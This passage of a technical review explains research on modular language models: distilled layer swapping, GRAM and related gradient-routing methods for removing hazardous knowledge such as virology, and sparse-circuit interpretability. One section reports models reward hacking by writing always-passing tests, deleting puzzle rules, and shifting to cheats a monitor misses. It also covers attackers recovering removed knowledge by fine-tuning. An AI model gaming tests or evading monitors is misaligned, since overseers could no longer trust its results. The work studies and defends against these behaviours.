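- The residual stream must have the same width in both models. This excludes students that have also lost dimensions, as NVIDIA's smaller models have.

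The alignment term was less essential. It made the results more stable, especially when only the first or last few layers differed between the two models. But the method still worked when the student was trained only to predict text, so the shared starting weights seem to provide much of the alignment. The method also worked on an existing pair of models, BERT and its distilled version DistilBERT, with no new training. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 gave less consistent results.

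Kangaslahti and colleagues also compared their models with two methods that only prune layers. ShortGPT deletes the layers that change the stream's direction least, and LaCo merges neighbouring layers into one. With either method, removing a few layers left the model almost unable to produce written answers. At around 3 billion weights, the pruned models' multiple-choice accuracy was close to guessing. The boomerang models did much better on both kinds of test, but they contain layers that were trained on 2.1 billion tokens after the cut, while the pruned models had no retraining.

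A stricter test compares the boomerang models with models distilled individually at each intermediate size. The boomerang models did about as well at the smaller sizes and better at the larger ones. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect that the distillation text was worse than Qwen's original training data, so retraining damaged good weights that the boomerang method later restores. Results with Pythia as the teacher support this. Pythia was originally trained on the text collection used for distillation, and the individually distilled models did better than the boomerang models.

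### Smaller generalists

None of these methods sorts a model's skills into separate parts. NVIDIA ranks components by their importance for a broad mixture of text and trains every size to imitate the parent on all of it. The 12B model scores lower than the 30B model on every test in the table, but it retains some ability on each. EMO's groups, by contrast, can be good at one subject and poor at others.

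Jin and colleagues looked for complementary strengths more directly, by combining the predictions of all five sizes to try to beat ShellElastic's largest model. The best fixed mixture only equalled it, and simpler mixtures did worse. They also trained a small network to weight the sizes separately for each token, but within 50 steps it gave all the weight to the largest model. For 71% of tokens, at least one smaller model gave the correct token a higher probability than the largest did. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because the figure would be 80% by chance if the five models were equally good and their errors unrelated.

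Nested models are separable in a limited sense. The inner model works without the outer weights, but the outer weights have only ever worked with the inner ones, so there is no reason to expect them to run alone. A developer also couldn't remove a dangerous skill by cutting away the outer weights, because that weakens all skills together and leaves a basic version of each. In boomerang distillation, one student layer can replace two teacher layers because the student and teacher layers read and write the residual stream in a compatible way. Being interchangeable in this way doesn't mean that the layers have distinct functions.

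Where a nested model can be cut also depends on its training. *Telescopic Language Models* (2026) reports that when a nested family of the kind Godey and Artzi built is cut at a depth that was not one of the trained sizes, its perplexity is between 100 and 100,000. The model is then as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among that many equally likely tokens. MatFormer's untrained mixtures of widths do work, but each layer in them uses a width it was trained at.

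## GRAM: modules trained so that a capability can be removed

The expert groups in EMO emerge without labels, so its developers don't decide in advance what each group will know. A developer who wants to withhold a particular skill, such as advanced virology, needs more control. One reliable method is data filtering, which leaves virology papers out of the training data. But a model trained without them can't help a vaccine laboratory either, and a developer who wants to offer versions with and without the skill has to train two models.

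Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to get both from a single training run. Most of the team works at AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives a network a small removable module for each kind of sensitive knowledge and controls which weights learn from which text.

### Choosing which weights learn

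GRAM relies on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, a forward pass computes the network's prediction. A backward pass then computes the slope of the loss *L* with respect to each weight, which determines how training changes that weight. For a value *v* inside the network, the backward pass adds up the slopes from every later value *u* that *v* feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a factor α that depends on the training example:

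$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, no learning signal passes along that connection, although the forward pass still uses it.

Suppose a toy network predicts the sum of two weights, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and the right answer for virology text is 5. Ordinary training splits the correction equally between the weights and ends at *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. If training is routed so that virology text can change only *b*, it ends at *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. Both networks predict 5, but deleting *b* leaves 3 in the ordinary network and 2 in the routed one, which is what *a* contributed before the network was trained on virology text.

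Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then rebuilds it. Images of the digits 0 to 4 trained one half of the code and images of 5 to 9 trained the other, with a penalty that kept the code sparse. A separate decoder given only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Restricting the data alone would not have achieved this, because when an autoencoder was trained on only five of the digits, the other five could still be rebuilt from its codes with little error.

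One experiment routed a single token, "California", in a language model with 303 million weights. Whenever "California" was the next token, the learning signal could pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", so related knowledge had gathered there even though only "California" was routed.

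A test on a model with 0.7 billion weights was closer to the intended use. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The deletion damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two virology documents. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above on web text, so the removal was selective, though only after the repair.

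### One training batch of each kind

GRAM adds its modules before training starts. Each MLP block becomes a large core MLP with several small MLPs beside it, one for each restricted domain. The output of the block is

$$h_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{in})$$

where *E* with index 1 is the core MLP, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Unlike the experts in an MoE model, the modules have no router. During training, the label on the data determines which of them run. The attention layers and everything else in the network belong to the core, so a module can't run alone. The sub-models are the core by itself and the core with any selection of modules.

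In the main experiment, the modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Every batch of ordinary web text runs through the core and updates it. With a probability of 0.2, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns from the batch. Roland and colleagues call this probability "core robustness".

A batch of virology papers runs through the core and the virology module together, so the module can use the core's knowledge of English and general biology and only has to add what the core lacks. The virology module always learns from the batch, while the core learns from it with a probability of 0.5, called the auxiliary spread. The other three modules neither run nor learn.

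Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version, in which the core is frozen whenever the model trains on virology text.

### Measuring skill in training time

Roland and colleagues compare models by compute ratio, which converts a loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data, record its loss on each domain as training proceeds, and fit a curve to the results. For a model with final loss ℓ on a domain, the curve gives the number of steps *s* at which the baseline had the same loss:

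$$L(s) = A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{model})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{baseline})}$$

The constants *A*, *s*₀ and α come from the fit. Suppose that *A* is 30, *s*₀ is 0 and α is 0.25, and that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 30 / 10,000^0.25 = 3.0. The baseline reached a loss of 3.3 after (30 / 3.3)⁴ ≈ 6,830 steps, so another model with that loss has a compute ratio of 6,830 / 10,000 ≈ 0.68. In this example, a 10% higher loss is equivalent to about a third less training.

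The ratio should be at least 1 for a skill the model should keep, while lower is better for a removed skill. Even a model trained without any text from the removed domain scores above zero, because it learns something about the domain from general text. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did halfway through its training, when the baseline had already learned a good deal of virology.

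Setting the two probabilities involves a trade-off between preserving the retained capabilities and removing the others. In a small model trained on children's stories, increasing auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 raised the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general text and from 0.88 to 1.04 on the retained topics. But the ratio also rose on the removed topics, from 0.69 to 0.89, because the core had learned them too.

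Core robustness determines how well the core performs when modules are added or removed. At a setting of 0, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module switched on, because the modules had never run on general text. At 1, some module was always present in training, and the core scored only 0.79 alone. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the core scored about 0.93 with or without a module.

### Stories without aliens

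The children's stories come from a collection of two million, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues made four topics removable and used the other 44 as general data for a model with 26 million weights. As a standard, they trained five separate models: one on the 44 general topics alone, and four that each added one removable topic. The table gives Roland and colleagues' compute ratios for each topic:

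| Topic | Filtered out | GRAM, module off | Included in the data | GRAM, module on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.637 | 0.612 | 0.952 | 0.966 |
| Aliens | 0.689 | 0.691 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| Bygone eras | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.962 | 0.926 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.945 | 0.929 |

With a module off, GRAM scores within 0.03 of the model trained without that topic. The table also shows that there can be little topic-specific capability to remove. A model trained without stories about bygone eras still scores 0.90 on them, presumably because the other stories teach nearly everything needed for them.

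One test story begins with a boy called Samuel, who hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, the story was still coherent but had no aliens, and Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

DEMix, an older design, has a separate expert for each domain and no shared core MLP. It scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep. Each expert had to learn basic English from its own small share of the data. GRAM avoids this because its modules always work alongside the core. With 20 removable topics instead of four, GRAM still scored around 0.9 on the topics it kept, and its scores on removed topics rose only modestly. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a similar method, developed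 at the same time, for removing a large number of individual facts.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The next experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of core data (web text, code and general scientific papers) and about 40 million tokens for each restricted domain. Lisp stands in for specialised code, such as a company's internal software. Without general papers in the core data, a module might learn only what a scientific paper looks like.

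Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering and two alternatives that take less compute. The first trains a model on general data, freezes it and adds a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each domain. An adapter stores its changes to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a matrix of 1,600 by 6,400, which has about 10 million weights, an adapter of rank 128 has 128 × (1,600 + 6,400), or about 1 million, weights. The second, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that further trains a model already trained on all the data, to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on text from the domains to be forgotten.

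They then imitated an attacker. For each removed domain, they fine-tuned the model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, and recorded the best result. The scores are averages over five configurations, which keep either no restricted domain or exactly one:

| Method | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
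| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

MaxEnt seemed to remove the most knowledge, but fine-tuning restored almost all of it, so it was still in the weights. Fine-tuning restored much less with GRAM, but the increase of 0.087 was still nearly twice that for data filtering, which suggests that the core had learned a little of the restricted knowledge.

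It is hard to tell why GRAM outperformed filtering on the domains it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute the lead to learning that carries over from one restricted domain to another, since each filtered model saw at most one. But GRAM's training also sampled the restricted text at three to four times its share of the data, partly to compensate for a problem in how the training code combined gradients.

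LoRA did as well as GRAM here and is simpler to add to an existing training process. The conference abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which describes an earlier version of GRAM, reported that it preserved capabilities better than LoRA, but the later results do not support that as a general claim. In a model with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues also built GRAM's modules as low-rank adapters and LoRA's adapters as small MLPs. The shape of the module made little difference, so any advantage of GRAM has to come from its training procedure.

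A module can also be partly on. Increasing the multiplier on its output from 0 to 1 raised the skill steadily from its removed level to about the baseline's, while performance on general text stayed the same. A developer could therefore give a user partial access to a domain.

### Sixteen models from one training run

If *N* counts the core and all the modules, there are *N* − 1 modules. Each can be on or off independently, so there are 2^(*N* − 1) possible models. GRAM's four modules give 16 models, and ten modules would give 1,024. Data filtering would need a separate training run for each model.

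This count is only useful if the modules work together. In the main experiments they never trained that way, since at most one module ran at a time. Roland and colleagues compared the model with only the virology module on to the model with all four on, and did the same with LoRA's adapters:

| Compute ratio on | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
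| General text | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.761 |
| Virology | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.780 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.760 | 0.949 | 0.723 | 0.790 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.650 | 0.963 | 0.601 | 0.829 |
| Lisp | 0.070 | 0.843 | 0.103 | 0.844 |

GRAM lost about 0.06 on general text and 0.04 on virology, whereas LoRA lost 0.19 and 0.17. Training on general text with randomly chosen modules may help GRAM here, but Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation. They also didn't report results for the ten combinations with two or three modules switched on.

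The effect of removing a module varies widely between domains, which the averages in the earlier table don't show. Removing the Lisp module takes away nearly all of the model's skill at Lisp. But without the cybersecurity module, the model still predicts cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did three-quarters of the way through training. Much of what those papers contain evidently also occurs in ordinary code, web pages and computer science papers, so removing a module can't remove that knowledge.

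### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes. They increased the training data along with the model and kept the restricted domains at 1% of the general data. The table gives average compute ratios for the three removed domains when the model keeps only virology:

| Weights | Filtering | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM | GRAM, after fine-tuning |
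|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 1.051 | 0.704 | 1.089 |
| 200 million | 0.540 | 0.787 | 0.567 | 0.843 |
| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.579 | 0.494 | 0.613 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.449 | 0.420 | 0.448 |

As models get larger, removal works better and GRAM comes closer to filtering. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over to every domain. A larger baseline learns more that is specific to nuclear physics, so a model without that data falls further behind it. However, the ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed skills in absolute terms than smaller ones.

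The apparent gain in resistance to attack also has a simpler cause. The attacker always gets about half a million tokens per domain, which is over a fifth of what the smallest baseline was trained on in each domain but only about 0.2% of what the largest was trained on. An attacker with more text could recover more of the capability, even from a filtered model.

The results for 2 and 5 billion weights each come from a single run. GRAM's virology score at the largest size, 1.506, is also an artefact, because for that run the team fixed a fault in how the training code combined gradients but kept the extra sampling of restricted text that had compensated for it.

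### When half of the labels are missing

So far, every document came with a correct label. In practice, a classifier has to find the virology among billions of web pages, and it will miss some. Roland and colleagues therefore hid the labels of half the training data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated all unlabelled text as general text. GRAM ran the core and every module on the unlabelled text and updated all of them.

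| Method | General text | Domains removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| Data filtering | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.986 | 0.854 | 0.857 |

GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed domains against 0.85 for filtering, so it removed far more knowledge. Fine-tuning then closed over 60% of the gap, which suggests that some of the missing knowledge was still in the core and easy to recover. This test required a different GRAM design, with modules about an eighth of the usual size. The test also hid a random half of the labels, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document.

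The proposed explanation is absorption, an idea from Cloud and colleagues. The virology module first learns useful features from labelled virology papers. It also runs on unlabelled virology papers, where it predicts much of the text correctly. This leaves little error for the core to learn from, so the core doesn't develop the same features. The module may also get better at virology from the unlabelled text. Absorption requires the module to run on unlabelled text, which the restricted expert in DEMix doesn't do. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, DEMix failed to remove the unwanted knowledge unless every example had a label.

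Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), sets aside a removable part of the network. In their experiment, this part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. Text labelled for removal runs through the whole network but updates only the removable part. Text labelled as general runs with that part set to zero. Unlabelled text runs through and updates the whole network. One training run therefore produces two models, one with the removable part and one without it.

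In one set of experiments, models were trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the skill to remove. Leakage, the share of unlabelled Spanish that reached the rest of the network, was estimated from how much Spanish an ordinary model would need in training to do equally well. In one run, the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish. With the removable part gone, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was 0.7%. For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. GRAM's leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, although even the largest of these models is tiny.

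Shilov and colleagues also looked at where unlabelled text would change the network. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger updates in the removable part than elsewhere, as absorption predicts. But the remaining weights received updates of similar size from both languages. These results support the absorption explanation but don't settle it, because the size of an update doesn't show what the network learns from it.

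A more realistic test used SGTM to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The labels applied to whole articles, so some biology remained in articles on medicine or chemistry. SGTM removed more biology than a filter that dropped biology articles, and more than a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also kept more of those neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. However, the model learned general knowledge more slowly, equivalent to wasting about 5% of the computation. Fine-tuning restored biology to its original level after 350 steps with SGTM or the strict filter, and after 325 with the weaker filter. It took only 50 steps with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of the subject.

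Both GRAM and SGTM have to be applied while the network is being trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move dangerous biology knowledge into removable experts after training. The model was tested on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. With SGTM's masking rule alone, it still answered 68.4% of questions correctly after those experts were removed, because the rule keeps new knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't remove the knowledge already there. Extra steps to steer the router lowered the score to 64.3%, measured before a final clean-up.

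### Removing a habit learned from rewards

Gradient routing can also isolate behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. If the reward is imperfect, the model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. One remedy is a monitor that detects cheating and lowers the reward, but this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

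Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor differently. They freeze a trained model and add two small adapters, "retain" and "forget", which are both active while the model attempts tasks. If the monitor flags an answer, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength. Otherwise both adapters learn. The monitor's flags don't affect the reward, so the model isn't rewarded for evading the monitor. After training, they delete the forget adapter. To prepare the retain adapter for this, they also train it alone on a separate set of tasks where cheating is impossible.

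They tested the method, GRAFT, on Qwen3-8B with a number puzzle. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model returns its solution with a program that tests it, so the model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes. It can also remove the rule that each number may appear only once, or swap in an easier puzzle. Of these cheats, the monitor could detect only fake tests.

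When Ward and colleagues lowered the reward for fake tests, the model stopped writing them but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. The monitor would have detected no cheating. Under GRAFT, the full model wrote fake tests in up to 38% of answers, but deleting the forget adapter brought every kind of cheating close to zero. The share of puzzles the remaining model solved without cheating was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The routing was essential, because when both adapters learned from every answer, deleting one still left cheating at about 22%.

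In a larger test, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating attempts were labelled. The GRAFT version never cheated on 99 new tasks, even when prompted to. With the same prompt, the model without fine-tuning cheated on about 30% of the tasks, as did one trained only on honest attempts. They note that refusing such an instruction isn't always desirable, but the result shows how thoroughly the training suppressed cheating. Without the prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and each method was run only once, which was not enough to tell them apart.

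Something other than absorption may be the reason. In the number puzzle, the undetectable forms of cheating never developed, perhaps because fake tests already earned the full reward and other forms could not earn more. That can't explain the programming test, where the examples were fixed in advance. Another possibility is that the forget adapter makes all cheating likely during training, so the model already predicts examples of it well and they cause only small updates. Ward and colleagues looked for the pattern of updates that Shilov and colleagues had found, but did not see a strong separation.

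The method can also fail if the full model comes to cheat every time, because it then gets no training on the real task. Honest answers train both adapters, so some of the useful skill may be stored in the forget adapter and lost when that adapter is removed.

### Overlapping knowledge and later training

Data filtering has the same difficulty with overlapping knowledge as GRAM. Cybersecurity stayed at 0.76 without its module, and a developer who wanted it lower would have to restrict ordinary computer science as well. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible for some skills, whatever the method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the share of training steps that used SGTM from 0% to 100%, producing models in which the unwanted subject was separated from other knowledge to different degrees. Unlearning did less harm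 to other knowledge in the models with greater separation.

Every GRAM model was trained only to predict text. Companies train such models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and nobody has tested whether the modules stay separate through this training. If it updates the core on conversations about viruses, it could add some of the knowledge that routing kept out. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

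Loss is also the only measure in these experiments. It usually tracks performance on real tasks, but it averages over all the tokens in a text. In examples that Roland and colleagues chose as illustrations, switching off a module mainly raised the loss on specialist words such as "fission". These results don't show whether the model could still help someone carry out a dangerous procedure, and the models were too small to test this meaningfully.

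A user could get around even complete removal by pasting virology papers into the prompt. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the article by Roland and colleagues asked whether removal would still matter once models can infer the missing knowledge. A reply argued that it would, because the user would have to supply a great deal of text, and the company running the model could notice. The company could not notice this if it released the weights and others ran the model themselves.

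## Circuits extracted from weight-sparse transformers

Researchers who want to understand a sub-model need one small enough to inspect weight by weight. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code with almost all weights set to zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the task, which they call a circuit. Some of these circuits fit in a single diagram.

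### Training with almost every weight at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every dimension, or channel, of the residual stream, so features can spread over many channels and overlap. Gao and colleagues wanted to discourage this by giving each neuron only a few connections.

Most of their models have eight layers and 2,048 channels. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They keep all the weights at the start of training, then gradually fewer over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can return if it grows large enough to displace another.

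A weight-sparse transformer has to learn its skills with few connections, unlike a network pruned after training. Reducing the number of non-zero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better, because each neuron has fewer connections and training can choose from more possible arrangements of them.

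### Learning which parts to keep

In each task, the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, and in another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node can be a neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or the point where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To choose the nodes, Gao and colleagues freeze the model's weights and give each node *i* an adjustable number τ. The node stays if τ is positive. Otherwise, its activation *x* gives way to its average over the training text. In simplified notation, the search minimises

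$$L = L_{task} + k\sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad x_i \rightarrow m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

The sum counts the nodes in the circuit, and *k* sets the penalty for each one. The mask *m* jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is not useful for training. Gao and colleagues use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. They then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

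Michaud and colleagues scored neurons one at a time before pruning Llama. A learned mask is optimized over all the nodes together, so it can account for backup nodes and for nodes that only work in combination. In the sparse models, this method produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution scores. The search takes a lot of compute for such small tasks, since Gao and colleagues ran it 256 times for each model and task, with different settings each time.

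### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The model's vocabulary has a single token for an opening parenthesis followed by a double quotation mark, and another for a parenthesis with a single mark. The circuit works in four steps:

1. The opening token writes to the residual stream, using different channels for single and double marks.
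2. Two neurons in the first MLP block read these channels. One is positive after either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and copies the type as its value. The last token's query is roughly the same positive number whatever the text, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark.
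4. The copied value makes a double mark more likely if it is positive and a single mark more likely if it is negative.

To illustrate the attention step with invented numbers, suppose the opening token gets an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens get 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the opening token receives 148.4 / (148.4 + 9), or about 94% of the attention. If the type is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head passes on +0.94 or −0.94.

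The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges in the whole model. The circuit uses nine of them, and the rest play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues also checked one node on ordinary training text. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it was a particularly clear example, and others have less consistent meanings.

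### Counting brackets, and failing on long lists

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket or a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues reduced the circuit for this task by hand to seven nodes and four edges, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate.

One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head attends almost equally to every token, so it averages the channel's values over the text and writes this average to the residual stream as a measure of nesting depth. A head in a later layer compares the measure with a threshold and makes a double closing bracket more likely if the measure is above it.

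An average is a poor substitute for a count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
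| Flat list after a comment containing a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then found them in the full sparse model. As nested lists got longer, the depth signal weakened and the model stopped closing them correctly. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests they use a similar method, although a different mechanism could fail on long lists too.

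The prediction is good evidence that this circuit reflects what the full model does, because Gao and colleagues had not used long lists to find the circuit. But the circuit is less isolated than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. For the variable task, Gao and colleagues gave only a partial explanation, in which one attention head links the variable's name to its type and another retrieves the type later.

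### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues tested whether each circuit was sufficient for its task by freezing every node outside it, and the circuits still performed their tasks. They tested necessity by freezing only the nodes inside the circuit, and the rest of the model did badly. At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted Python equally well.

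Counting edges favours sparse models. Two groups of ten neurons have 100 edges between them when fully connected, but only ten when they have a tenth of the connections. This may explain part of the 16-fold difference. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using small models trained on children's stories. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks. On a third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

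### What the frozen averages do

Freezing a node at its average, known as mean ablation, removes the information it carries about a particular text but keeps its usual effect on later nodes. Suppose a node's activation is 1 on half of texts and 3 on the rest, and its connection to a later neuron has a weight of 0.5. The node is frozen at its average of 2, so it always adds 1 to the neuron's input. Setting the node to zero would remove that contribution and might stop the neuron from working normally.

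OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the quotation circuit as still working when the rest of the model is removed. In the experiment, however, the rest of the model still supplies these constant values, which an engineer would lose by copying only the 12 nodes and nine edges into a new file.

The engineer could add each constant to the bias, a fixed number in the input of the node that receives it. Normalisation is harder to reproduce. Before each block, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size, which depends on all 2,048 channels. Gao and colleagues apply their masks after this step, so even channels that the circuit never reads affect the size of its inputs. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final outputs to correct its confidence, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. The circuit is therefore a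 small set of parts that vary while the rest of the model is held fixed, and an independent model would need some of what is held fixed too.

Gao and colleagues preferred mean ablation to pasting in activations from a partner text, because pasting misses anything that is the same in both texts. In the variable task, for example, both texts in a pair use the same variable name, so pasting would miss the nodes that copy it. A test stricter than both methods replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activations with its activations from randomly chosen texts. In early experiments, this test was much harder for circuits to pass.

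### Circuits that the model does not use

A search over thousands of nodes may find a combination that performs a task in a way the full model never does. Drori tested this by pruning two-layer sparse models. In the simplest task, the model reads text such as "when leo ran to the beach" and has to continue with "he" or "she", which took only about ten nodes. Drori then changed the correct answers to nonsensical ones, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate.

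Some nodes also changed their function. In a circuit for recognising questions, one node was negative on questions and close to zero on other sentences. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head that normally attended to the name attended equally to every token. The circuit worked only because its remaining nodes were almost inactive except at names.

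The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name, but during pruning the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs used this shortcut and were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time.

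Drori set deleted nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their average values. Drori now thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. A researcher who commented on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. The results are therefore a strong reason for caution about learned masks, but they do not show that the circuits Gao and colleagues describe are wrong. Drori limits the criticism to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is useful.

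Normalisation can help a circuit succeed in a way the full model doesn't. Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 1 in favour of the right answer, and normalisation divides the total by 20, giving 0.5. If a circuit keeps only two of these nodes and the stream shrinks with them, normalisation might divide by 4, again giving 0.5. With the original divisor, the result would be 0.1. When Drori kept the full model's divisors, circuits became much larger. They generalised better to names of the same gender in one model but worse in another, so this change did not solve the problem.

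Another commenter suggested testing a circuit against an adversary that chooses which nodes outside the circuit to switch off. A circuit that depends on one particular set of deletions would fail. The long-list test on the bracket circuit addresses the same worry by comparing the circuit's predictions with the behaviour of the intact model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights instead of searching for a circuit. They delete one weight at a time and record where in ordinary text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is a two-digit number". To test the rule on new text, they check that restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes most of the damage, and that restoring it everywhere else does not.

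About 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model passed a strict version of this test. The rate was 9.6% for one of Drori's sparse models, 1.5% for a matching dense model and 0.4% for Pythia-70m. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to understand, regardless of the pruning method's faults. But most of the weights did not pass, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what it contributes.

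### The cost of sparse training

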